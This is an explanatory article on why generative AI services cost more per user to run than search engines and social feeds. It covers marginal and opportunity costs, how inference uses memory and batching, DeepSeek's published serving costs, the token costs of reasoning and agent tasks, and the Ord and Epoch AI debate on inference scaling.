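# Why generative AI services cost more to run per user than search and social media, and how far cheaper models can close the gap

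## What it means to serve one more user

Generative AI services, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, produce text, code or images in answer to a request. Most people use them through a website or phone app with a free version, as they do search engines and social networks. But a search engine or social network mostly finds and ranks material that already exists, while an AI company runs a very large mathematical model for every reply. How much the costs differ, and how much of the difference cheaper models can remove, depends on what one counts as the cost of serving a user.

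### Fixed and marginal costs

A firm pays its fixed costs however much it produces. Its marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson explains the distinction with a widget factory, where the land and machines are fixed costs and the raw material is a marginal cost. Suppose the factory cost $1,000 and each widget takes $10 of material. The owner will keep selling at any price above $10, even without ever recovering the $1,000, because each sale still brings in more than the material costs. Marginal cost therefore sets a minimum price.

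Writing a search engine is a fixed cost, and so is creating an AI model. Digital products were unusual because they cost so little after that. As Shapiro and Varian (1999) wrote in *Information Rules*, "Information is costly to produce but cheap to reproduce." A few years later, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian observed that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost, although makers of physical goods almost never face such costs because nearly every production process runs into a capacity limit. For information goods, he called this cost structure the baseline case. In his course slides, *The Information Economy*, Varian (1998) gave the condition behind it as "no significant capacity constraints".

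In their survey *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2019) argued that a marginal cost of zero changes economic models rather little, since the firm still faces a demand curve and still picks the most profitable price. They put more weight on digital goods being non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. This lets a seller bundle thousands of songs or films into one subscription at almost no extra cost.

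A finished AI model's file is non-rival, since it is as easy to copy as a song, but the chip time needed to run the model is rival, because capacity busy with one person's reply is not available for another's. B&FT's *Why generative AI costs money every time you use it* (2026) gives the popular version of this contrast by comparing AI with Microsoft Word, which cost a great deal to write but costs very little to send to another customer.

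Online services never fitted the textbook picture exactly either. Huang and Sundararajan (2006), in *Pricing Digital Goods*, pointed out that internet providers and companies that host online software add capacity in blocks. Each new block of servers costs a fixed sum and then handles a fixed amount of extra use at no further cost, so total cost rises in steps. Economists had been modelling the extra use within each block, which costs nothing, and leaving out the cost of adding blocks.

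### An invented example

Suppose a free service earns 10 cents per user per month from advertising and spends $900,000 a month on staff and offices. Each server costs $1,000 a month and handles 100,000 users. Adding a user costs nothing until the servers are full, when the next user requires another $1,000 server. Over millions of users, this averages out to one cent per user per month.

A second hypothetical service has the same advertising income and staff but runs an AI model. Each of its machines costs $3,000 a month and can handle only 10,000 users, so the machines cost 30 cents per user per month.

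| Users | Monthly result at 1 cent per user | Monthly result at 30 cents per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −$0.81 million | −$1.1 million |
| 10 million | $0 | −$2.9 million |
| 100 million | +$8.1 million | −$20.9 million |

At one million users, both companies lose about a million dollars a month. The first breaks even at ten million users and profits from further growth, because each additional user brings in nine cents more than they cost. The second loses another 20 cents on each additional user, so growth can't make it profitable. It has to earn more from each user, limit what each user can do, or reduce the 30-cent cost of serving them.

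Companies buy hardware in blocks for both services. The services differ in how many users one block can serve, and engineering can change that number.

The average cost per user can also hide large differences between users. Suppose that of every hundred users of the AI service, ninety send a few questions a month and cost 2 cents each, while ten use it all day and cost $2.82 each. The average is still 30 cents, but the company makes money on the ninety light users. This variation matters little for an advertising-funded feed, because heavy users cost little to serve and see more advertisements.

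### Models, tokens and margins

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with numbers representing the user's text. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters. Training sets the parameters, chiefly by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusting them after each error. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that training costs between $1 million and $400 million per model. This is a sunk cost, because it stays the same however many questions the model later answers. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and serving cost is what the provider spends on computing to do so. Both training and inference usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which are chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once, or on similar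 chips known generally as accelerators.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Du distinguishes tokens from e-books and software licences because a buyer can't store or resell them and uses them up as the model produces them. Companies that build products on someone else's model usually pay by the token through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The list price is the published rate per million tokens. In March 2026 Du collected list prices for 318 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models. Input prices ranged from one cent to $150 per million tokens.

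Nobody can work out the serving cost from a list price alone, because the price may include a large profit or none. Critics often value a subscriber's usage at list price, get a sum far above the subscription fee and treat the difference as a subsidy. David Rosenthal repeats such figures in *AI's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a blog post that sharply criticizes how AI companies price their products, but he adds that they do not give the real cost of generating the tokens.

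Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models, subject to the licence. Supplying another download costs almost nothing, as with a textbook digital good, but running the model costs money. Thompson points out that users of such models avoid the leading companies' markup but still have to find the computing power.

In company accounts, cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering a service, which for an AI company includes the computing used to answer customers' requests. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost, and revenue per user is revenue divided by the number of users over some period. With 100 million users, each invented service takes in $10 million a month. The first spends $1 million on servers, so its gross margin is 90%. The second spends $30 million, so its gross margin is minus 200%.

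Companies usually book training under research and development rather than cost of revenue. Sacra, an investment research firm, warns against calculating Anthropic's gross margin from its revenue and total computing spending, because that spending covers more than serving customers.

### Short-run and long-run marginal cost

At four in the morning, most of the AI service's machines are idle. The company pays $3,000 a month for each machine whether or not anyone uses it, so one more request adds only the cost of a little electricity. This is the short-run marginal cost, the extra cost when capacity is fixed. If ten thousand new people use the service during working hours, the company needs another machine, which adds 30 cents a month per new user. This is the long-run marginal cost, the extra cost once the company has had time to adjust its capacity.

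The gap between the two depends on how demand varies over the day. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, notes that unused chip time cannot be stored and sold later. Providers also cannot add capacity instantly, because a machine must first load the model's weights, often tens to hundreds of gigabytes, which takes seconds to minutes. They therefore keep enough machines ready for the busiest hour, plus a margin. On one public marketplace, Zhu found that traffic in the busiest hour was 2.6 times traffic in the quietest. A fleet just large enough for such a peak runs at 69% of its capacity on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin.

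Those percentages directly affect the long-run cost of a token. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and can write two million tokens an hour. Fully loaded, it produces a million tokens for $1. At 69% the cost rises to $1.45, and at 63% to about $1.59. *Beyond Benchmarks* (WiNGPT Team, 2025) reports the same tendency in measurements of language models, with marginal cost falling as output rose, though returns to scale diminished.

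Providers try to fill quiet hours by selling batch jobs, which can wait, at a standard discount of half the list price. In Zhu's model, the most profitable price for such work is midway between the ordinary price and the effective cost of capacity. When chips are idle, that cost is close to zero, so the best price is about half the ordinary one. The standard discount is therefore consistent with a very low short-run marginal cost, but it is weak evidence for one, because the discounts are round numbers that don't change with how busy the fleet is.

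When all the GPUs are busy, serving one more request displaces another. Thompson calls this opportunity cost and thinks it matters more than marginal cost for the large AI companies. He gives the example of Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew less than investors had hoped after the company kept many of its new GPUs for its own products and researchers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said Azure's growth would have been over 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

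Thompson was answering the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who had written in January 2025 that "marginal costs now exist again" and that the economics of the internet era were ending. Thompson replied that electricity costs a fraction of what the chips do, so a company that already owns chips will always run them, and that the chips themselves are a fixed cost. Much of the disagreement comes from the different lengths of time they have in mind. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, distinguishes "full cost", which includes the price of the hardware spread over its life, from "marginal cost", which leaves that price out and applies once the hardware has been bought.

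The low number is right for a company with spare chips tonight, but the higher one is better for judging whether a free service can keep growing, because the company has yet to pay for the chips that next year's users will need. St. Amant (2026), of Microsoft, writes in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* that hardware purchases, spread over time, make up a large percentage of the cost of serving AI, and that use per user is rising exponentially. If so, a service would need more chips even with a constant number of users.

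Long contracts for computing power carry the opposite risk. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that the company's customers can leave at any time. If demand fell, the cost of serving each additional request would drop to almost nothing, but Anthropic would still owe the money.

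### The common claim about AI users

Jacobin's *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over*, a magazine article from June 2026, gives the usual view of AI's economics, which is that every new user of generative AI adds a large running expense with each question asked, far more than any social network has had to bear. In the terms defined above, the article claims that long-run marginal cost is high, and higher than that of any earlier free service of comparable reach.

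Advertising could plausibly cover the cost of a chatbot answer. Rijo (2026), writing for the advertising trade in *Explaining inference cost*, compares an answer that costs under a cent to compute with an advertising rate of $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents a view. On those numbers, one advertisement would cover the cost of the answer beside it, but many answers carry no advertisement and some requests cost far more than a cent.

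The size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a person makes 100 web searches a month at a tenth of a cent each and asks a chatbot 20 questions at half a cent each. The chatbot costs five times as much per request, but each service spends 10 cents a month on this person. If the search engine earns $5 a month from them and the chatbot earns 50 cents, serving them takes 2% of the search engine's revenue and 20% of the chatbot's. These figures are invented, and the following sections use real ones to compare costs per request, per user, per minute of use and per dollar earned.

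## How a chat reply uses computing power, compared with a search or a feed

Suppose someone pastes a 1,000-token email into a chatbot, asks for advice and gets a 500-token reply. The provider's machines read the email first and then write the reply. Providers charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, mainly because writing leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle, while reading uses it well.

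### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

Both stages consist of forward passes, in which the chip runs the text through all the model's layers of parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

The computer has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all 1,000 tokens at once. This stage, called prefill, suits GPUs well, and their arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs.

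The model can't generate the reply all at once, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the writing stage, called decode, it normally makes a separate pass for each token, which means 500 passes here. The chip's own fast storage is far too small to hold the whole model, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again in every pass.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and do two quadrillion low-precision operations a second. For each token, it takes 21 milliseconds to read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters and 0.07 milliseconds to do the 140 billion operations needed. With a single user, the chip's processors would be idle over 99% of the time while it reads from memory, and it would write about 47 tokens a second. At a rent of $2 an hour, that costs nearly $12 per million tokens.

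Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, almost entirely determines the speed in this example. It has been improving more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The fast memory beside these chips also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper.

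Decode needs memory for a second purpose. To choose each token, the model uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values. Recomputing them at each step would be wasteful, so the computer stores them in a KV cache. Prefill creates the cache, and each new token adds to it. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model whose cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation therefore fills 36 gigabytes, nearly half the memory of an H100.

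### Sharing a machine among many users

Once the chip has fetched a set of parameters, it can use them for many people's replies before fetching the next set. This is called batching, and it is the main reason chatbots are affordable. In Erdil's simplest model, the best batch size is the one at which the chip spends as long on arithmetic as on reading parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter example, that is about 300 replies at once, and the cost falls from nearly $12 per million tokens to about 4 cents.

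Providers can't reach the 4-cent figure in practice. The model leaves only about 10 gigabytes free on an H100, too little for 300 conversations' caches, and if the provider spreads the model over several chips, they lose time exchanging results at every layer. Erdil's fuller calculation includes these delays. Its most efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, uses seven H100s to generate 136 replies at once, each at 107 tokens a second, for about 27 cents per million tokens. That figure also assumes that a much smaller model drafts part of each reply for the large one to check.

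According to Erdil, the delay in passing results between chips limits the speed of a reply in short conversations more than memory does, although memory is usually described as the bottleneck. Doubling memory bandwidth alone would shorten the time between tokens in these conversations by about 20% at most. Memory bandwidth matters much more in long conversations.

Replies also vary in length, so a server that waited for the longest one in each batch would waste capacity. Servers avoid this with continuous batching, which replaces each finished reply with a new request. As more requests share a GPU, its output typically rises much more than its power draw, so each token uses less energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that batch size can change the energy per token several-fold.

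Users in a batch share the parameters, but each has a separate conversation and so a separate KV cache. *SnowballCost* (2026) accordingly splits the cost of decode into two terms. The cost of reading the parameters falls in proportion to the batch size. The cost of reading the cache does not fall, and grows with

> (prompt length × reply length) + (reply length² ÷ 2)

For the 1,000-token email and its 500-token reply, cache reading comes to 625,000 tokens in total. A 5,000-token reply would bring it to 17.5 million, or 28 times as much cache reading for ten times as much text. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer face this same increase. For a 100,000-token conversation on Mistral Large 2, Erdil calculates that cache reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens at $2 per GPU-hour, and a larger batch doesn't lower that cost.

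Model design can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 uses. The compression requires more arithmetic, but this is often worthwhile because the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but the machines still need enough memory for all 671 billion.

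Batching also cancels much of the saving in memory reads, because different tokens select different experts. If the choices were random, Erdil's formula implies that ten tokens would use about 27% of DeepSeek-V3's experts and a hundred would use about 96%. A server with a hundred users would therefore have to read nearly the whole model at every step, as it would without experts. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, concludes that a model with experts needs many more simultaneous users than an ordinary one to reach the same economies of scale.

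DeepSeek has enough users to keep a large serving system busy, and described that system in early 2025 in a post titled *Day 6: One More Thing, DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*. For decode, it spreads the experts, with some duplicates, over 144 GPUs, so that each GPU holds only two per layer and receives enough tokens for each. Prefill runs on a separate group of 32. At $2 per GPU per hour, the full set of 176 costs $352 an hour, whether it has ten users or ten thousand. A company with ten users would choose a smaller setup, but each GPU would do much less work.

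### Reusing earlier work

A chatbot usually resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, because the model stores nothing between requests. Over a conversation of ten exchanges, each with a 100-token question and a 400-token reply, the model receives 23,500 tokens of input, of which the user typed 1,000.

With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous exchange and processes only the new tokens. This also works across users when many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. DeepSeek stores the cache on disk, and on the day its report covers, 56.3% of input tokens came from the cache. For its R1 model, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million cached input tokens and $0.55 per million for the rest.

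### The cost of a token

All of these techniques affect cost by changing how many tokens a machine produces in an hour. The relation is simple:

> cost per token = hourly hardware price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × hardware utilisation)

Tokens per second here means the machine's total output across all users' replies when it is fully loaded. Hardware utilisation is the share of that output the machine delivers over the day.

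DeepSeek reported that a machine with eight GPUs generates about 14,800 tokens a second in decode. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the machine costs $16 an hour and generates 53.3 million tokens in that time, so a million output tokens cost $0.30 and the 500-token reply costs $0.00015 to generate.

This calculation leaves out utilisation because DeepSeek's published rates are daily averages that already include the nodes' idle time. In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the reported rates of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens a second per node, the input would occupy 95 nodes all day and the output 131. The total is within one node of the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek said it used. Applying a utilisation rate would therefore count the idle time twice.

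The $0.30 figure excludes the cost of reading input. Dividing the whole day's cost of $87,072 by the 168 billion output tokens gives $0.52 per million, or $0.00026 for a 500-token reply and the average of about 1,800 input tokens that went with it. Reading cost only about 6 cents per million tokens, including cached ones, but there were 3.6 times as many input tokens as output tokens.

DeepSeek's cost also depends on what it does with its spare machines. It used 278 nodes at the daytime peak and moved some of them to research and training at night. A company with no other use for them would have paid for all 278 around the clock, raising the cost to $0.64 per million output tokens. The cost also depends on rental prices. Kobrosly (2026), in *The Economics of AI Inference (as of Q2 2026)*, found H100s renting for between $1.49 and $3.90 an hour. At those rates, DeepSeek's $0.30 would become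 anywhere from $0.22 to $0.59.

DeepSeek is the only source for its own traffic, but others have reproduced the speed. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, tested DeepSeek's model under steady load on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per node with 2,000-token prompts, at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. If the machines averaged 66% of that rate over a real day, the cost would be $0.30. The 66% is in the middle of Zhu's estimate of average utilisation for a fleet sized to its busiest hour, which was 63% to 69%. The match with DeepSeek's figures is partly luck, since DeepSeek used a different GPU (the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) and its conversations were longer.

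Electricity is a small part of the cost of a chat reply. Google researchers measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about two thousandths of a cent. Machines that Google keeps idle for sudden traffic or breakdowns used 10% of the energy. Their share of the hardware cost is probably larger, because an idle machine draws less power than a busy one but costs as much to own.

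### DeepSeek's theoretical profit

DeepSeek also calculated that its revenue that day would have been $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's prices, including $2.19 per million output tokens. Its computing costs were $87,072. It described this as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, meaning that profit would be 5.45 times cost, which is equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because its V3 model sold for much less than R1, people using the website and app paid nothing, and there were discounts at night. It did not publish the real total, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered that day's computing, leaving out training, research and staff. The calculation is good evidence that API customers paying R1's prices more than covered the cost of serving them, but it is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek as a company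 made money.

### Between the cost and the price

At a list price of $20 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply sells for one cent, 67 times what it costs DeepSeek to generate. The leading companies listed their flagship models at $12 to $50 in July 2026, so $20 is a realistic price. Much of the 67-fold difference may be real cost rather than markup.

The model may be larger. Using a 2023 report of GPT-4's unpublished design, Erdil estimated that a fleet of H100 chips could serve Llama 3 70B for $0.27 per million tokens and GPT-4 for $4.53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their current models, so outsiders have to guess.

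Faster replies also cost more, because the provider has to run fewer of them at once on each machine. *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("performance per dollar"), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares R1's costs at different speeds on Nvidia's GB300 system, a cabinet of 72 newer GPUs. A million tokens costs $0.07 when each user gets 88 tokens a second, $0.38 at 162 and $3.27 at 235, so going 2.7 times faster costs about 47 times as much. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a much larger model, also produces less per GPU at higher speeds on an older chip, Nvidia's B200. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gave its output as 255 tokens a second per GPU when each user received 75 a second. SemiAnalysis measured only 117 when each user received 100.

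DeepSeek delivered 20 to 22 tokens a second to each user, or around 15 words, which is faster than people read. At that speed, a node producing 14,800 tokens a second writes about 700 replies at once. Customers pay for higher speeds mainly when nobody is reading along, such as when a program waits for the model to finish before taking its next step.

Here is one invented way of getting from DeepSeek's cost to a $20 price, assuming that cost rises in proportion to active parameters:

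| Change | Cost per million output tokens | Cost of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's decode cost | $0.30 | $0.00015 |
| Five times the active parameters | $1.50 | $0.00075 |
| Chips half as busy over the day | $3.00 | $0.0015 |
| Faster replies, halving output per chip | $6.00 | $0.003 |
| List price | $20.00 | $0.01 |

The provider in this example has a gross margin of 70%, so its price is 3.3 times its cost. The rest of the 67-fold gap comes from the extra computing.

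Outside estimates of actual costs vary widely. In *AI inference is obviously profitable*, Goedecke estimates about $1 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100 chips, mostly for the hardware, whose price is spread over five years. Kobrosly suggests $1.50 for mid-range commercial models. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note from the investment data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates $6 to $8 for a leading model, which would leave a gross margin of about 70% at a price of $25. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, since they cover models of different sizes, but the two lower ones are a poor guide to what the most capable models cost.

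### A web search

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers download web pages, and the engine builds an index listing the pages that contain each word. When someone searches for "repair bicycle chain", the engine looks up the list for each word, finds the pages that appear in all three lists and ranks those, without reading the web again.

The engine can also do part of the ranking in advance. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports a US judge's disclosure that Google scores pages on quality and popularity, among other things, and that most of its quality signal comes from the page itself. A score that depends only on the page needs calculating once for each version of the page, however many people later search for it.

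For common queries, the engine can also save the finished results and reuse them for the next person who asks. Prompt caching does something similar for chatbots but saves much less computing, because the model still has to write a new reply.

Search engines do run neural networks on queries. In 2019, Google began using BERT, a language model it had published in 2018, in its search engine. The larger published version has about 340 million parameters, under a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's active ones. But if an engine ran a model of that size over 100 passages of 200 tokens each for every search, it would do about 14 trillion operations, more than a third of the 37 trillion that DeepSeek-V3 needs to write 500 tokens. The engine could process the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and so use its chips far more fully than in decode. It can also run the model only on the few pages that simpler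 methods have already picked out.

### A social feed

When someone uploads a video to a social network, the company converts it into a few standard formats and stores copies near its users. The company pays nothing to make the video. Each viewing uses some network capacity, but a million viewers receive the same files.

Choosing what to show each person does require new computation. When the app opens, the social network gathers hundreds or thousands of candidate posts, and a neural network predicts how likely this user is to watch, like or skip each one. The app then shows the posts with the best scores.

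Suppose a feed has 500 candidates and its ranking model does 100 million operations on each. One refresh then takes 50 billion operations, about two thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 does for one token. The 500-token reply takes as much arithmetic as 740 refreshes, or about 15 days of use by someone who refreshes the feed 50 times a day. These feed numbers are invented, and if the ranking model did 100 times as many operations per candidate, fewer than eight refreshes would match the reply.

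### Which differences are fundamental

Feeds and chatbots both run neural networks for each user, and their computation per request differs in amount rather than in kind. Search engines and social networks also have machines that sit idle at night, as chatbots do, though to a different degree. A social network could spend as much on ranking as a chatbot spends on short answers if it thought a better choice of posts would bring in enough advertising.

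The more lasting difference is that a chatbot has to compute what each user receives, and the work grows with every token of the reply. A feed uses about as much computing power for a ten-second video as for a ten-minute one. Reuse reduces the work of processing prompts and reading the model's parameters, but the company cannot send one reply to a million people who asked different things.

Today's usual models produce that reply one token at a time. Ma and Patterson describe diffusion models, which instead draft all the tokens together and then improve them over several steps. These models need more arithmetic but avoid the memory bottleneck of decode, and chip makers can add arithmetic capacity more easily than they can relieve that bottleneck. A diffusion model would still have to compute a separate reply for each user.

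Search engines now also show AI-written answers above their links, so some searches include the cost of a short chat reply. If a question is common, the engine can store the answer and show it to everyone who asks, which brings the cost per reader back to about that of an ordinary results page. A chatbot's advice on a pasted email can't be reused this way, because it is useful only to the person who asked for it.

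## Requests that cost far more than a chat reply

A 500-token reply to a pasted email is near the cheap end of what people now ask AI models to do. The same service may also work through a maths problem for several minutes, read a long contract or spend an hour repairing a program. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-5 at the time of its experiments, which were $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those rates the email reply costs about 0.6 cents. These are list prices, not serving costs, so they are more useful here for comparing requests than for estimating dollar amounts.

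### Reasoning and long documents

Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The user may see only a summary, but the model generates every token, and providers charge for these reasoning tokens as output. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token reply to the email, the request costs 10.6 cents, 17 times as much as before.

The provider's work can grow faster than the bill. The longer output requires about 105 times as much cache reading, according to the formula in the previous section.

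A long input is expensive even when the answer is short. A 500-token summary of a 100,000-token document costs 13 cents. A follow-up question costs under 2 cents if the provider still has the document cached, but caches expire. Anthropic's charge for storing one depends on how long it lasts, and one of the standard periods is five minutes. Someone who asks a second question after a long break may pay for the whole document again.

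### An agent task in tokens and dollars

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and chooses an action, such as opening a file. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the history, and the model then reads the whole history to choose its next action.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 40 steps, starting with 10,000 tokens of instructions. In each step the model writes 400 tokens and the tool returns 1,600, so the history grows by 2,000. The model reads 88,000 tokens in the last step and 1.96 million across all 40. Nearly all of that is text from earlier steps, which the provider can read from its cache.

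| Request | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost at GPT-5's prices | Compared with the email reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.006 | 1 |
| Same, with reasoning | 1,000 | 0 | 10,500 | $0.11 | 17 |
| Summary of a long document | 100,000 | 0 | 500 | $0.13 | 21 |
| Agent, 40 steps | 88,000 | 1,872,000 | 16,000 | $0.50 | 81 |
| Agent, 120 steps | 248,000 | 15,232,000 | 48,000 | $2.69 | 431 |

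The 40-step task uses about 1,300 times as many tokens as the email reply but costs only 81 times as much, because a cached input token on GPT-5 costs one-eightieth as much as an output token. Without caching, the task would cost $2.61. Tripling the number of steps raises the cost more than fivefold, since each step adds to what all the later steps must read. *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 40-step task would cost about $1.07 if cached input were a tenth of the ordinary input price.

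The invented task is close to what researchers have measured. Bai and colleagues ran eight models as agents on 500 real bug reports from the standard test SWE-bench Verified, four times each. An agent task used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question that the model answered by reasoning alone. If each step adds a similar amount to the history, the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, which is slower than the "exponential" growth to which they attribute the gap. In a closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest part of the bill in every phase of the work. It is also the largest item in the invented task, at 23 of the 50 cents.

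The cost of a task is hard to predict. When the same model worked on the same bug four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Software engineers' estimates of how long a bug would take to fix only weakly predicted token use. About 7% of the bugs they rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly, consistently guessing too low.

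Much of the extra spending did not improve results. Success rates rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, while the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on bugs that none of them could fix than on bugs that all of them could, apparently because they could not reliably detect which bugs were beyond them. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, a Chinese model.

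This waste suggests that better agents could be much cheaper, but trimming the history doesn't always lower the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a study of what engineers' token use measures, cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to find the missing material again. It also cites a comparison of harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop, in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold with the same model.

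Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025, but newer ones also differ in how efficiently they use tokens. *SWE-bench Science* (August 2026) compared agents on 119 programming tasks from scientific software. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% on the first attempt with a moderate number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used more input tokens and solved 42%, and GPT-5.6 solved 40% with much shorter outputs.

### Ord's argument that progress needs longer outputs

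The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that longer outputs account for most of the recent improvement in AI models. Since late 2024, developers had been training models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting models score much higher on tests but also write much more, and Ord tried to separate how much of the improvement came from the training itself and how much from the longer outputs.

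He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote to estimate how it would have scored had it written no more than the older model. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the training alone added 6 percentage points, and writing up to 30 times as much added another 28. Longer outputs accounted for 82% of the gain on those problems, 63% on a test of graduate-level science, and 92% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

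The evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, and Ord concedes that the 92% partly results from his fitting a straight line to scores that can't go above 100%. But longer outputs account for most of the gain on all three tests.

If Ord is right, the company pays for this improvement every time someone asks a question, whereas it paid for earlier ones through training, which is a fixed cost. Each answer uses 30 times as many tokens, and Ord points out that such costs "can't be made up in volume".

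Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, written later the same month, estimated how much more training a company would need to replace long outputs, using charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing per answer raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times longer answers would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Increasing this training was cheap at first because it was such a small part of the total training cost, but Ord thought the leading companies were close to the point where another tenfold increase would multiply that total.

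### Epoch AI's reply

The research group Epoch AI published a response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, in February 2026. The paper accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, and that hard tasks can be expensive when a model first becomes able to do them. But it argues that the expense does not last, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

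Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, reached the same score with about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about threefold. That rate over eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, the lower end of Epoch's very rough general estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. At the upper end, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first completed it would cost $500 two years later.

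Epoch cautions that very small models may never become good general agents, however developers train them, which would slow the decline it measured. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so a trend measured on benchmarks may exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become. Epoch adds that its earlier figures on falling token prices are not ideal evidence here, because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs are useful.

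It also gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points, and better training methods can change the slope. Ord's claim about training costs is less well supported than his claim about where the gains came from.

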